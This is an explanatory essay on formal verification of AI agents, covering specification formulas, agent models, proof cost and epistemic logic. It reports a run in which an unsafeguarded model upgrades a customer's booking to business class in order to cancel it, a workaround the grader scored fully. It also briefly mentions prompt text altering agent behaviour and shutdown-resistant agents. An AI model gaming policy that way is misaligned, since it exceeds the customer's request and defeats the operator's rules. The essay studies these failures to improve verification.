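# Writing Correctness Properties for AI Agents and Human-Like Reasoners, and Why It Is Hard

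## What a proof about an agent has to state

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property. Engineers have used it for decades on chip designs, compilers and operating-system kernels, mostly where a failure would be serious enough to justify the labour. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every input the model allows. Some researchers hope to get the same kind of assurance for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task by choosing actions, such as querying a database or sending a message, and reacting to the results.

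A verifier needs three inputs: an agent model, which is a mathematical object that represents the agent; an environment model, which represents everything the agent interacts with, including people; and a correctness property, which is a formula that separates acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour. The full set of such formulas for a system is its specification. The verifier tries to produce either a proof that the agent model satisfies the property in the modelled environment or a counterexample, which is a concrete run in which the property fails. Sometimes it produces neither, because no procedure can settle such questions for every program. Somebody has to write each input, and a proof applies only to the models and property as written.

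### A rule for a booking agent

An airline might use a software agent to handle reservations. The agent consists of a language model with two tools: "get reservation", which returns the details of a booking, and "cancel reservation". The airline wants the agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it, so that it works from the actual record rather than a number the customer misremembered or the model invented.

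The example comes from He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, who built a framework that checks the plans of such agents against company policy. They represent one run of the agent as a trace: the list of its tool calls in order, each with the name of the tool, the arguments and the result. Over traces, the airline's rule becomes a formula of first-order logic:

∀ c₁ : (Cancel, (x, reason), r). ∃ c₂ : (Get, x′, r′). c₂ ≺ c₁ ∧ x = x′

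The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ≺ means "happened before" and ∧ means "and". Read aloud: for every call c₁ that cancels a reservation x, there is a call c₂ that looks up a reservation x′, such that c₂ happened before c₁ and x′ is the same reservation as x. (Temporal logic, a family of logics for the order of events, has its own way of writing this.)

This trace satisfies the formula:

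1. Get(RES123) → booking details
2. Cancel(RES123, "other") → cancelled

And this one violates it:

1. Get(RES456) → booking details
2. Cancel(RES123, "other") → cancelled

In the failing trace, the agent looked up a booking first, but it was somebody else's, which violates the clause x = x′.

It helps to look for odd traces that pass. An empty trace passes because the formula's condition applies to "every cancellation" and there are none, so an agent that refuses all work complies. He et al. therefore score separately whether the agent completed the customer's task. A trace also passes if the lookup returned an error, since the formula puts no condition on the result r′. The person who wrote "look it up first" in the policy manual presumably meant that the agent should get an answer.

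### What the proof covers and what it leaves open

He and colleagues require the language model to write a plan before any tool runs. The plan is written in a small programming language, as a graph of states with the permitted steps between them. It serves as the agent model, and they prove nothing about the language model itself. The environment model is a set of contracts, one per tool, each with a condition on the inputs and a guarantee about the outputs.

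Suppose the plan is to look up the reservation, compute the hours since booking, cancel if the result is 24 or less, and otherwise stop. The verifier steps through the plan with a step counter and a log of calls. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the lookup happens at step 0, the calculation at step 1 and the cancellation at step 2. The lookup and the cancellation both take the same variable as their reservation number, whatever its value. The path that ends in a refusal contains no cancellation. Both paths satisfy the formula and the plan has no others, so the result holds for every reservation and every booking date.

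The same plan fails a different airline rule, which requires the agent to confirm before cancelling that the passenger has flown none of the flights. The log of such checks is empty on the path that leads to cancellation, so the verifier rejects the plan before the agent touches a real booking. Because a language model can depart from its own plan, a monitor also checks each proposed call against the formulas during the run and blocks any that violate them. On 50 airline tasks with 24 formulas, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini committed 29 violations without any safeguards and none with all of them. The share of tasks it finished without a violation rose from 34% to 60%.

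All this depends on assumptions that He and colleagues list. The most important is that the contracts describe the tools accurately. If the airline's database returns yesterday's record, the customer may lose a seat even though the theorem about the plan still holds.

A proof can close the gap between the code and the specification, where the program does something the formula forbids, to the extent that the models are faithful. The world-specification gap is the difference between the formal property and what people wanted in the world. A proof cannot close this gap because the formula is the only statement of those wishes that it uses.

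A run from the same experiments illustrates the world-specification gap. A customer asked to cancel two reservations. GPT-5.4-mini, running without safeguards, upgraded one to business class and then cancelled both. The airline's policy allows cancellation of business-class tickets, so the upgrade let the agent cancel a ticket that it otherwise could not have. He and colleagues call this an unintended workaround, but the benchmark's grader gave the run full marks.

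The lookup rule holds on this trace. Other formulas in the set fail because the agent never checked whether the passenger had already flown. For the upgraded booking, the agent could satisfy both cancellation formulas by adding just one flown-status check and one more lookup after the upgrade. The eligibility formula accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup showed as business class, and none of the 24 formulas forbids buying an upgrade to qualify for cancellation. A verifier could therefore certify a plan that upgrades a booking in order to cancel it.

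These problems arose despite careful work. After a language model drafted the formulas, he and his colleagues went through the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark, and while auditing the results they still found wrongly encoded rules to correct and missing ones to add.

### From sorting a list to dealing with a customer

The textbook case for verification is a sorting routine. Its specification requires that each element of the output be less than or equal to the next, and that the output be a rearrangement of the input. If someone left out the second condition, a routine that always returns the empty list would be provably correct. But anyone who knows what sorting is can quickly check that the two conditions together capture it, because "less than" and "rearrangement" are already mathematical notions and the routine affects nothing except the list it returns.

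The lookup rule is nearly as easy to state. Its atoms, the basic predicates that make up the formula, can be checked in the log, which shows whether one tool ran with a given number before another. But the airline cares about whether the agent cancels only what the customer wants cancelled. A formula for that needs an atom for "the customer consented", and no tool call corresponds to it. The customer may have typed "just get rid of it" about a different booking. They may have misunderstood the fee, or the agent may have talked them into cancelling.

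Whether the property holds then depends on what the agent believed about the customer's wishes, what it was planning when it chose its wording, and how people respond to such wording. Each of these must appear in the agent model or the environment model before a proof can begin, and models of people are much worse than models of databases.

### Proposals to make AI safe by proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that powerful AI should run only as proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will meet a formal specification, and hardware would not execute anything else. They expect the verified code to be ordinary software rather than a neural network, since the insides of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the algorithms and write both the code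 and the proofs.

Proofs are attractive because checking one is quick, even when finding it takes an enormous search. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line Python checker for one proof system. A sound checker will not accept a proof of a false theorem, however clever its author, so people need not trust the AI that wrote the code.

They also argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, some possible behaviour violates it, and a hostile superintelligence may well find that behaviour. Even if this is right, it concerns only violations of the property as stated. The business-class upgrade violates none of the airline's formulas once the agent has completed the paperwork, so proving that the agent satisfies them would not rule out the upgrade.

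Tegmark and Omohundro split the work into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge, creating the specification, generating the code, and generating the proof. They would leave the specification to humans, with AI assistance, and they consider generating the code and the proof the "really hard" steps. They postpone requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" in favour of ones that are easy to state formally, such as that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials.

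Both men also co-wrote a broader programme, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which defines a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This is the classical scheme with a more ambitious environment model. The guarantee may be a proof of perfect compliance or something weaker, such as a bound on the probability of violation or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing power grows.

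Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model because without one a verifier can only relate inputs to outputs, and the properties people care about relate inputs to outcomes. For example, an agent might send a cancellation that leaves a traveller stranded in Denver. The cancellation is an output, but the verifier needs a model of flights, hotels and the traveller to derive the outcome, which is that the traveller is stranded.

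Dalrymple and colleagues also rank specifications by how much safety each kind would bring if it worked, from level 0 (none) to level 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want in all contexts). Hand-written formulas for limited, tractable properties, such as the airline's 24 rules, are at level 3. Level 6 consists of hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety properties, and they show why these are hard to write with the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, so the formula needs a very detailed world model. Forbidding advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would instead require the verifier to have a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about the edge cases of harm.

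Dalrymple and colleagues reply in several ways to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An AI that could reliably carry out elaborate and dangerous plans would also be evidence that sufficiently accurate models are possible. And every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

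The last reply seems right. The other two are weaker than they appear. With ε at one in a thousand, the formula guarantees only about 37% after a thousand steps, and an agent that handles bookings all day soon takes that many. The dangerous planner's success would show that a good model exists, possibly in the planner's own weights, but not that people can write one down and audit it, which a trustworthy guarantee requires. Some people who like verification are wary for similar reasons. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports it as one part of a portfolio but complains that many papers on it substantially over-claim.

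### Proofs get cheaper, statements do not

The steps that Tegmark and Omohundro called really hard have been getting easier. They report that a language model from OpenAI proved 56.5% of the theorems in one large collection in 2020, and that a system from Meta proved 82.6% two years later. Proof is already routine for the booking agent. In work by He and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini wrote plans using a library of ready-made sub-plans, and 65 of 68 plans passed an automatic verifier within eight retries, with no proofs written by hand. These plans are short, with a median of eight states. An operating-system kernel is far larger, and Tegmark and Omohundro describe verifying one, seL4, as a "gargantuan effort" by humans.

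Easier proving helps most where the property is easy to state. Memory safety, the guarantee that a program never reads or writes memory it is not allowed to access, is valuable and can be stated without knowing what the program is for, since memory errors are bad in both flight controllers and video games. Stating "the customer consented" does require that knowledge, and faster proof search does not help define it. As proving gets easier, stating the property takes up a growing share of the work.

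### Whether the property can be written at all

*On Solving Problems Before They Appear* (Shimi, 2021) is an essay on how anyone can gain knowledge about AI systems that do not exist yet. Koen Holtman, an independent safety researcher with a background in formal methods, objected in the comments that it left out the main strategy of modern engineering, which is to use mathematics to get a design that can be validated in advance. Engineers design bridges this way, he argued, rather than by tinkering. He held that the same approach works for AI, and that one can build agents with provable safety properties even when they contain superintelligent learning components.

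Adam Shimi, who had done a doctorate in a formal-methods laboratory, replied that formal methods are "abysmally slow" and "abysmally weak" for the job. Shimi's example of the slowness was CompCert, a verified compiler for the C programming language, which Shimi said took researchers two years and still does not cover the whole language. The weakness is more fundamental, because formal methods need a specification, and Shimi thought that providing one for alignment "would be on par with proving P != NP", the most famous open problem in theoretical computer science.

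Holtman agreed that trying to specify all human goals and morality in a single step would be pretty useless. Holtman proposed picking particular safety properties one at a time and constructing systems that provably have them, developing the proof and the design together. If the risk is mass death, Holtman argued, two person-years is well spent on a useful proof. Shimi did not object to small steps, but maintained that useful safety properties are incredibly hard to specify at that level, and asked for counterexamples. Holtman replied with a list of about a dozen papers, several of them on agents that do not resist being switched off. The list is mixed support for Holtman's position, since by Holtman's own description one of its best-known papers defines the desired properties but reports failing to design an agent that has them.

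Five years later, the complaint about slowness is weaker, at least for objects as small as the airline plans. The airline formulas also support Holtman's view, at least as a proof of concept, since two dozen small properties written in hours stopped real violations. But they all concern tool calls, their arguments and their results, whereas Shimi's doubt was about properties that would matter for a far more capable system. The central question is whether enough small properties like these would ever add up to safety, or whether the important ones all involve something like consent or harm that no log records, and the airline results are not evidence either way.

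In *High impact careers in formal verification*, Quinn Dougherty (2021) sorts the possible answers into three categories. Safety is *formally specifiable* if people someday write down what it is and then find a computational description that tools can work with. It is *informally specifiable* if they write it down but never find such a description. It is *nonspecifiable* if they never manage to write it down.

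For the booking agent, "Look up before cancelling" is formally specifiable and has already been formally specified. "Do not mislead the customer about the fee" might be informally specifiable, because a philosopher could give a decent definition that no verifier can use. "Treat customers the way a good clerk would" may be nonspecifiable, even though most customers could tell whether the agent had done it.

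Dougherty links these cases to different pictures of how AI goes wrong. If disaster comes from the accumulated average behaviour of many slightly misdirected systems, then precise implementation may not avert it, and people who expect that kind of failure tend to doubt that specifications will matter much. People who trust in specifications need to give the doubters a concrete story in which a certificate makes the difference between success and failure. A proof against a poor specification also makes people more confident in the system than they should be. Dougherty was pessimistic overall, but conceded that the line between formally and informally specifiable safety may be mostly a matter of tooling, since a property that takes ten times the engineering effort is in practice out of reach. On that view, making proofs easier to produce should move some properties across the line, but it won't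 help with a property that nobody has managed to write down.

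## Choosing a mathematical model of the agent

A correctness property can refer only to what the agent model contains. The airline's rules refer to tool calls because He and colleagues represent the agent as a plan made of tool calls. That model doesn't include beliefs, so it can't express a rule about what the agent believed when it cancelled. A theorem about beliefs requires a different model.

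Researchers have tried at least four kinds of model for an agent: a hand-written program with explicit beliefs and goals, a mathematically ideal decision-maker, a log of events, and the trained neural network itself. The choice of model determines which properties a verifier can state and, to a large extent, how difficult a proof will be.

### Programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans

Designers of satellites, robots and unmanned aircraft often separate the steering software, which handles continuous quantities such as thrust and heading, from the decision-making software, which picks destinations and reacts to emergencies. They often write the decision-making software as a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent.

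A BDI agent is a program whose data structures are named after mental states. Its beliefs are entries in a database about itself and its surroundings, and they may be wrong. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is working on now. The programmer also writes plans, each with a trigger, a condition on the current beliefs and goals, and a list of steps. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster give a plan for eating: if the goal is to eat, and the agent believes it has money but no food, it goes to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten.

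The mental vocabulary is a metaphor, but it is convenient for verification. To check whether the agent believes it has permission to taxi, a verifier searches the database for that belief.

Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis, Matt Webster and their colleagues at the University of Liverpool used this to verify an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft. Their method is model checking, which explores every possible execution of a program and tests the property at each state. If a sensor may or may not raise an alarm, for instance, the checker follows both possibilities. Their checker, AJPF, runs the agent's own code, so nobody has to write a separate description of the program that might not match it. The approach is still in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents partly because AJPF can check the code that the agent will run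 in operation.

In their first aircraft study, Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, wrote an agent with 44 plans and checked it against three of Britain's Rules of the Air. An aircraft that meets another head-on must turn right. Near an aerodrome it must make its turns to the left unless told otherwise. And it may not taxi without permission. They picked the first two partly because they can conflict. With B for "the agent believes" and □ for "at every moment", the head-on rule becomes:

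□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

To test the checker, they planted a typical programming error that removed the priority of collision avoidance over navigation. The checker found the error, which would make the aircraft start turning right to avoid the oncoming object and then turn left to follow its route.

They then improved the agent so that it responded to the other aircraft's likely intention, as a sensible pilot would. If the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, the improved agent infers that the aircraft is about to turn left and turns left too, even if the rule book requires otherwise. This behaviour violated the formula above, so they rewrote the formula to depend on what the agent believes about the other aircraft's intention. They could do this only because the model represented such beliefs. Checking the BDI version took minutes or hours, whereas a standard tool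 could check a simpler version, without beliefs or goals, in milliseconds.

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues describe a larger agent called the Executive. It takes a simulated aircraft from the ramp at one airport to the ramp at another, through phases such as taxiing, cruise, emergency avoidance and approach. It polls seven subsystems in turn, including the fuel sensor, the route planner and the link to air traffic control, and updates its beliefs from their responses. It then sends instructions such as "fly this route" rather than operating the controls itself. Of the 23 properties the team wrote, 15 came from interviews with experts about airmanship, meaning what a competent pilot does even though no rule requires it, and the rest came from the Rules of the Air.

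One of the 23 concerns old fuel readings. With ◇ for "at some moment from now on", it requires:

□(B fuel(level) ⇒ ◇¬B fuel(level))

Whenever the agent has a belief about its fuel level, it must eventually delete that belief. Otherwise the database could contain both an old reading and a new one, and the agent might approve a route based on the wrong one. The checker reported a violation in less than six minutes, after 28 states. The agent asked for its fuel level at three points in the flight but deleted the answer at only two. Flight simulations had missed the bug because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel.

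After the repair, the property held in a search that covered 365 distinct states and took just under two hours. The checker executed about 1.7 billion Java instructions, more than four million per state, because it has to run the interpreter for the agent's programming language as well as the agent. A language-model agent that reads free text has far more than 365 states.

### Correct given its beliefs

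On their own, these theorems establish very little about real aircraft, as the Liverpool group openly acknowledges. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) contrasts the traditional safety property □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with the property it checks instead, □B¬bad, "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening".

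Some researchers verify only the agent's decisions, because nobody has an exact model of the physical world, and a theorem about what an action does to the world depends on every assumption in the model. They work out which inputs the sensors can deliver and have the checker try every combination. The result holds however the world behaves, but it doesn't cover the effects of the agent's actions. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) also suggests verifying that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, because designers only partly know the environments of AI systems.

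Fisher and colleagues add a moral reason for writing properties about an agent's beliefs. People consider a pilot to have acted safely if the pilot took all the available information into account and competently made the safest choice, even if an instrument was broken. Properties about beliefs also distinguish a machine that knowingly chooses a dangerous action from one that does so unknowingly, which is a different problem.

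Their example is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The robot may still leave behind a person its sensors missed under the rubble. To conclude that the area really is empty, we must also assume that the sensors detect every survivor, which engineers have to establish by other means.

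Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, shows how easily a proof can rely on such an assumption without stating it. The example is a robot that cleans rubbish off a grid. To argue that the robot's program is correct, Winikoff gives each situation a score. The score is the total rubbish on all squares, with an unexplored square counted as worse than any dirty one, plus half of whatever the robot is carrying. Sensing, picking up rubbish and dropping it in a bin all lower the score. Moving leaves it unchanged, but the robot always does something else after a move. So the score must reach zero, at which point the grid is clean.

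The score is flawed because it counts the rubbish the robot believes is there. If the robot wrongly believes that a dirty square is clean, it never goes there, and it stops because it believes it has finished. If it wrongly believes that a clean square is dirty, it goes there and keeps trying forever to pick up rubbish that doesn't exist. Winikoff observed both failures when running the program.

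The exact form of the belief property matters too. □B¬bad requires the agent always to believe that all is well, whereas □¬B bad requires only that it never believe something is wrong. An aircraft with an unplugged sensor easily satisfies the weaker form. Webster and colleagues used this form for the rule that aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart. This was legitimate because their explicit model of the airspace adds the belief "separation unsafe" exactly when the distance falls below 500 feet.

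But the theorem is only as reliable as the airspace model. In the first version of the model, the two aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart, while in a more detailed flight simulator the same manoeuvre brought them within 820 feet. The model had let the aircraft change heading instantly. With a realistic rate of turn, its figure dropped to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than in the simulator. All three distances satisfied the separation rule, but if the rule had required 900 feet, the manoeuvre would have passed in the corrected model and failed in the simulator.

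For the booking agent, the weak point would be interpreting language. A developer could write a BDI program that cancels a reservation only if it believes the customer consented, and use a language model to turn the customer's messages into beliefs. Model checking might well prove that the program never cancels without that belief. But the language model would serve as the sensor, and the proof would not cover its accuracy, including whether it correctly classifies "just get rid of it" as consent or not.

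### An ideal maximiser

A theorist can also ignore the program altogether and assume that the agent does whatever best serves its objective. The standard way to make this precise is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. When the sets are finite, at least one policy is optimal from every starting state, and the value V(s) of acting optimally from s satisfies the Bellman equation:

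V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all next states s′. The agent model is now the single assumption that the agent follows an optimal policy, so a theorem about the optimal policy applies to every agent that does, whatever code it runs.

Suppose the booking agent gets a reward of 1 for cancelling the right reservation and 0 for cancelling a wrong one, after which the conversation ends. It can cancel at once, using a number that is right with probability p, or spend one step on a lookup that always finds the right record. The expected discounted reward is p for cancelling at once and γ, the discount factor, for looking up first, so every optimal agent looks up first if γ is greater than p. If γ is 0.99 and p is 0.95, we can prove that every optimal agent follows the lookup rule. If customers become more careful and p rises to 0.995, every optimal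 agent skips the lookup.

This kind of reasoning is good for exposing bad objectives before anyone builds the agent. Russell and colleagues repeat a textbook example about a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container onto the floor, the best policy is to repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. We can see that the objective should have been a clean floor without knowing how the robot works inside.

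The model is a much weaker basis for certifying a real agent, because real agents are not optimal and being nearly optimal does not help much. With the numbers above, skipping the lookup lowers the value by only 0.04, so an agent guaranteed to come within 0.05 of the optimum may skip it every time. Such approximate guarantees are also hard to get for agents that learn. Statistical learning theory supplies "probably approximately correct" bounds, but Russell and colleagues note that these mostly cover simple, fully observable settings, and that even there meaningful guarantees require prohibitively many samples.

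A Markov decision process also takes the probabilities P as given. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, drops this assumption. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple explanations dominate. Write aₖ for the action at step k, eₖ for the observation and reward that follow it, rₖ for the reward alone, and m for the last step. AIXI chooses aₖ to maximise

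Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Here ξ is the total weight of all programs that output e₁…eₘ when they receive a₁…aₘ as input. The alternating sums and maxima mean that, at each step through the last, AIXI averages over what the world may do next and assumes that AIXI itself will then choose the best action. AIXI learns because programs whose output doesn't match what it has already seen drop out of ξ.

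No computer can run AIXI, since no procedure can determine in general which programs will produce a given output. Hutter also defined a bounded version that considers only programs up to a length l and a running time t. It needs on the order of t · 2^l steps for each decision. If l is only 300 bits, 2^l is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real agent has to use shortcuts, and its mistakes come from those shortcuts, which the ideal model does not describe.

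AIXI is also separate from its environment, exchanging only actions, observations and rewards with it. The programs it considers are all computable and AIXI is not, so none of them can describe a world that contains AIXI. It can learn that an action leads to zero reward from then on. But its formula has a "max" at every later step, so AIXI plans as if the same maximiser will still be there, with its reasoning intact, whatever happens in between.

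Real agents run on computers that other people can switch off, and their memory is part of the world. A customer can paste text into the conversation that changes how the booking agent behaves for the rest of the session. An ideal maximiser has no state that corresponds to this change, so a property like "the agent's instructions remain as the airline wrote them" has to be expressed in a different model.

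### A log of events

For agents built on language models, the usual choice is to record what the agent does without modelling its internals. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, argue for treating these agents as software even though no single source file contains the program. An agent's behaviour depends on prompts, tools, memories and policies, some of which change while it runs. They propose representing an execution as a log of events, like the traces in the airline example. The verifier's designer chooses the vocabulary for describing these events. Any two agents that produce the same logs then satisfy the same properties, even if their internals differ.

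That freedom is a great advantage, but somebody has to decide how to turn a run into a log. Barke and Murali illustrate the difficulty with a shared resource r, which could be a file that only one agent should edit at a time. The property is that no one acquires r twice without a release in between. A parent agent acquires r and then delegates some of the work on it to a sub-agent. One way to record the run is this:

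1. acquire(parent, r)
2. release(parent, r)
3. acquire(sub-agent, r)
4. release(sub-agent, r)

Here the logger treats delegation as handing over the file, so the parent's release comes before the sub-agent starts. Another logger might reason that the parent remains responsible until the work is done, and write:

1. acquire(parent, r)
2. acquire(sub-agent, r)
3. release(sub-agent, r)
4. release(parent, r)

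The first log satisfies the property, but the second violates it at step 2, where a second acquisition follows with no release in between. Both logs describe the same run, and neither contains a mistake. They differ because delegation was a single act, and the vocabulary only has terms for acquiring and releasing.

Barke and Murali conclude that the translation from runs to logs must itself be a carefully defined formal object. For the file, the definition might state that delegating r counts as releasing it. This removes the ambiguity, but a person has to decide what delegation amounts to before any proof begins, and could choose a definition under which an awkward violation no longer counts as one. An airline whose booking agent uses sub-agents would likewise have to decide whether a lookup by one sub-agent permits a cancellation by another.

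According to Barke and Murali, three assumptions from ordinary software fail for agents, one of which is that there is a single correct log. Ordinary verification also assumes that the program stays fixed while it runs, but an agent may rewrite its memory, plans, instructions or generated code. The plan-first design of He and colleagues avoids this problem for short, predictable tasks, but is much harder to use when the agent has to improvise.

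The remaining assumption is that atoms have definite truth values. A program can compute whether one number is less than another, but a fallible model may have to judge whether food is "rotten". Suppose a classifier decides whether the customer consented, and it is wrong in 2% of conversations. A proof that the agent never cancels without consent then proves only that it never cancels unless the classifier reports consent. The unmanned aircraft's sensors raised the same problem, except that the errors there were in the agent's beliefs rather than in the atoms of the property.

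Logs also omit anything their vocabulary cannot express. Barke and Murali describe an email agent that must read a message before replying to it, with a log that records only reading and sending. If the agent reads the message, leaks a password and then replies, the log shows no violation. One remedy is to forbid everything the specification does not allow, so that any action other than reading and replying raises an alarm. This catches a password leaked through another channel, but not one included in the reply, because replying is allowed. It also stops harmless actions that nobody thought to permit.

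Designers can make logs more detailed by adding events for memory access, what the agent retrieved or what the customer confirmed. They can then state properties about whether the logged evidence supported an action. But a log of outward events does not determine why the agent acted. An agent that checks the fee to inform the customer leaves the same log entry as one that checks it to see how much it can get away with.

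### The trained network itself

A trained neural network is already a mathematical object. Its weights are numbers in a file, and its output follows from them by arithmetic. Using the network itself as the model of the agent therefore leaves out nothing about the computation, but proving anything about the network is hard.

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to reduce the computation needed for such proofs by using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They trained very small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to output the largest of K numbers. Each network had a single layer of attention, the mechanism that lets one position in the input draw on others, and lacked the other components that make up most of a real language model.

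The goal was to prove a lower bound on accuracy, of the form "this network gives the right answer on at least so many per cent of inputs". The obvious proof is to run the network on every possible input and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, so no bound could be tighter, but the computation required grows exponentially with K. With 64 possible numbers, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs when K = 4, and more than 10^18 when K = 10.

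A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, which requires an explanation of how the network works. For example, if attention reliably favours larger numbers, a proof can bound how badly the network might go wrong on a whole class of inputs without trying each one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a study of what makes interpretability explanations good, describes the general scheme. A verifier program takes the weights and an explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The bound should be close to the true accuracy and take as little computation as possible. If a network is right 99% of the time and the proof guarantees only 40%, the proof is valid but too loose to be very useful.

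Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs. They also found that the tightness of the bound can be used to grade the explanation, since an unfaithful explanation leaves more behaviour unaccounted for, and the proof must use a worst-case bound for that behaviour.

The same worst-case assumptions limit the method. Even a good explanation leaves small irregularities in the weights that follow no pattern, which the paper calls structureless errors. In a real run these errors might largely cancel out, but a worst-case proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the same harmful direction, and the allowances compound from one step of the calculation to the next. The paper names this as a key obstacle. It also reports little success in shortening the part of the proof about what the attention layer passes on to the output. It suggests replacing worst-case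 proof with heuristic guarantees about typical cases, which would no longer be formal verification in the sense used here.

Quinn Dougherty, whose three categories of specifiability appeared above, now considers this research close to a negative result. For toy networks on a toy problem, the work required for the proofs grew only slightly more slowly than the cube of the network's width. At a cubic rate, a network 500 times as wide takes 125 million times as much work, not counting the effect of more layers or a harder task. Dougherty regards the research as the last real chance to formally verify neural networks soon enough to matter, and now favours using proofs on the ordinary software around the AI.

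That verdict seems right for certifying whole models. Later work has used the method more modestly. *Evaluating Explanations*, which cites two follow-up papers, values compact proofs as a test that can be applied to any causal explanation of a network. Even with a better scaling law, we would still have to state the property to be proved, and "the customer consented" has no one-line definition like the one for the largest of K numbers.

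Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but a verifier cannot treat that text as the agent's formal state and ignore the weights. That would require the text to contain everything relevant that the model has worked out, and known rules to lead from the text to the action, as plans do in a BDI agent. The network computes internally and need not write down every step, so the text can leave out important ones. The only exact rule that leads from the text to the next action is the network itself, so a verifier would still have to prove things about the weights.

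The event log is the practical choice for today's language-model agents, and its users should expect theorems about what the agent does rather than why. A developer can get theorems about beliefs by moving the agent's decisions into a hand-written program, but loses much of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

| Agent model | What it contains | What a proof can establish | What it leaves out |
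|---|---|---|---|
| Program with beliefs, goals and plans | A belief database, goals, hand-written plans | The agent chooses correctly given its beliefs | Whether the beliefs are true; anything a language model does to form them |
| Ideal maximiser | An objective, and either known probabilities or a weighting over all computable worlds | What every optimal agent would do; faults in the objective | Limits on computing power, the resulting mistakes, and the agent's place inside its own environment |
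| Event log | Recorded actions and results, in a vocabulary the designer picks | The log satisfies rules about order, permissions and resources | Unrecorded events, reasons for acting, and any guarantee that another log of the same run would agree |
| Trained network | All the weights and the arithmetic that uses them | Lower bounds on accuracy, so far for toy networks on a toy task | Nothing about the computation, but the cost rules out proofs for large models |

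## Modelling what the agent knows

An airline might want its booking agent to cancel a reservation only if the agent knows that the customer consented. An event log doesn't record what the agent knows. A belief-desire-intention program does record beliefs, but it counts whatever it has put in its database as a belief. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, defines both for any agent, however it works inside. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright began the modern study of epistemic logic in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka introduced its usual interpretation in the 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*.

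On that interpretation, an agent knows a statement if and only if the statement is true in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one.

### Four situations, one visible fact

Take two facts: whether the reservation exists, and whether the customer consented to cancelling it. They combine into four possible situations, which logicians call possible worlds:

- w₁: the reservation exists and the customer consented
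- w₂: the reservation exists and the customer did not consent
- w₃: the reservation does not exist and the customer consented
- w₄: the reservation does not exist and the customer did not consent

The agent has run a lookup, so it knows whether the reservation exists, but it has no information about consent. It therefore cannot tell w₁ from w₂, or w₃ from w₄, but it can tell the first pair from the second.

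Suppose the actual situation is w₂. With K for "the agent knows that" and ¬ for "not", we can compute what the agent knows:

- K(exists) is true. The agent considers w₁ and w₂ possible, and the reservation exists in both.
- K(consented) is false, because the customer did not consent in w₂. K(¬consented) is false too, because the customer did consent in w₁.
- K(K(exists)) is true. In w₁ the agent would also consider exactly w₁ and w₂ possible, so K(exists) holds in both.
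- K(¬K(consented)) is true for the same reason. In w₁ and w₂ alike the agent does not know that the customer consented, so it knows that it does not know.

The last line matters because an agent can follow a rule like "if you don't know whether the customer consented, ask" only if it recognises when it doesn't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the same structure with a woman who can hear the hen in her yard but cannot tell whether there is also a dog.

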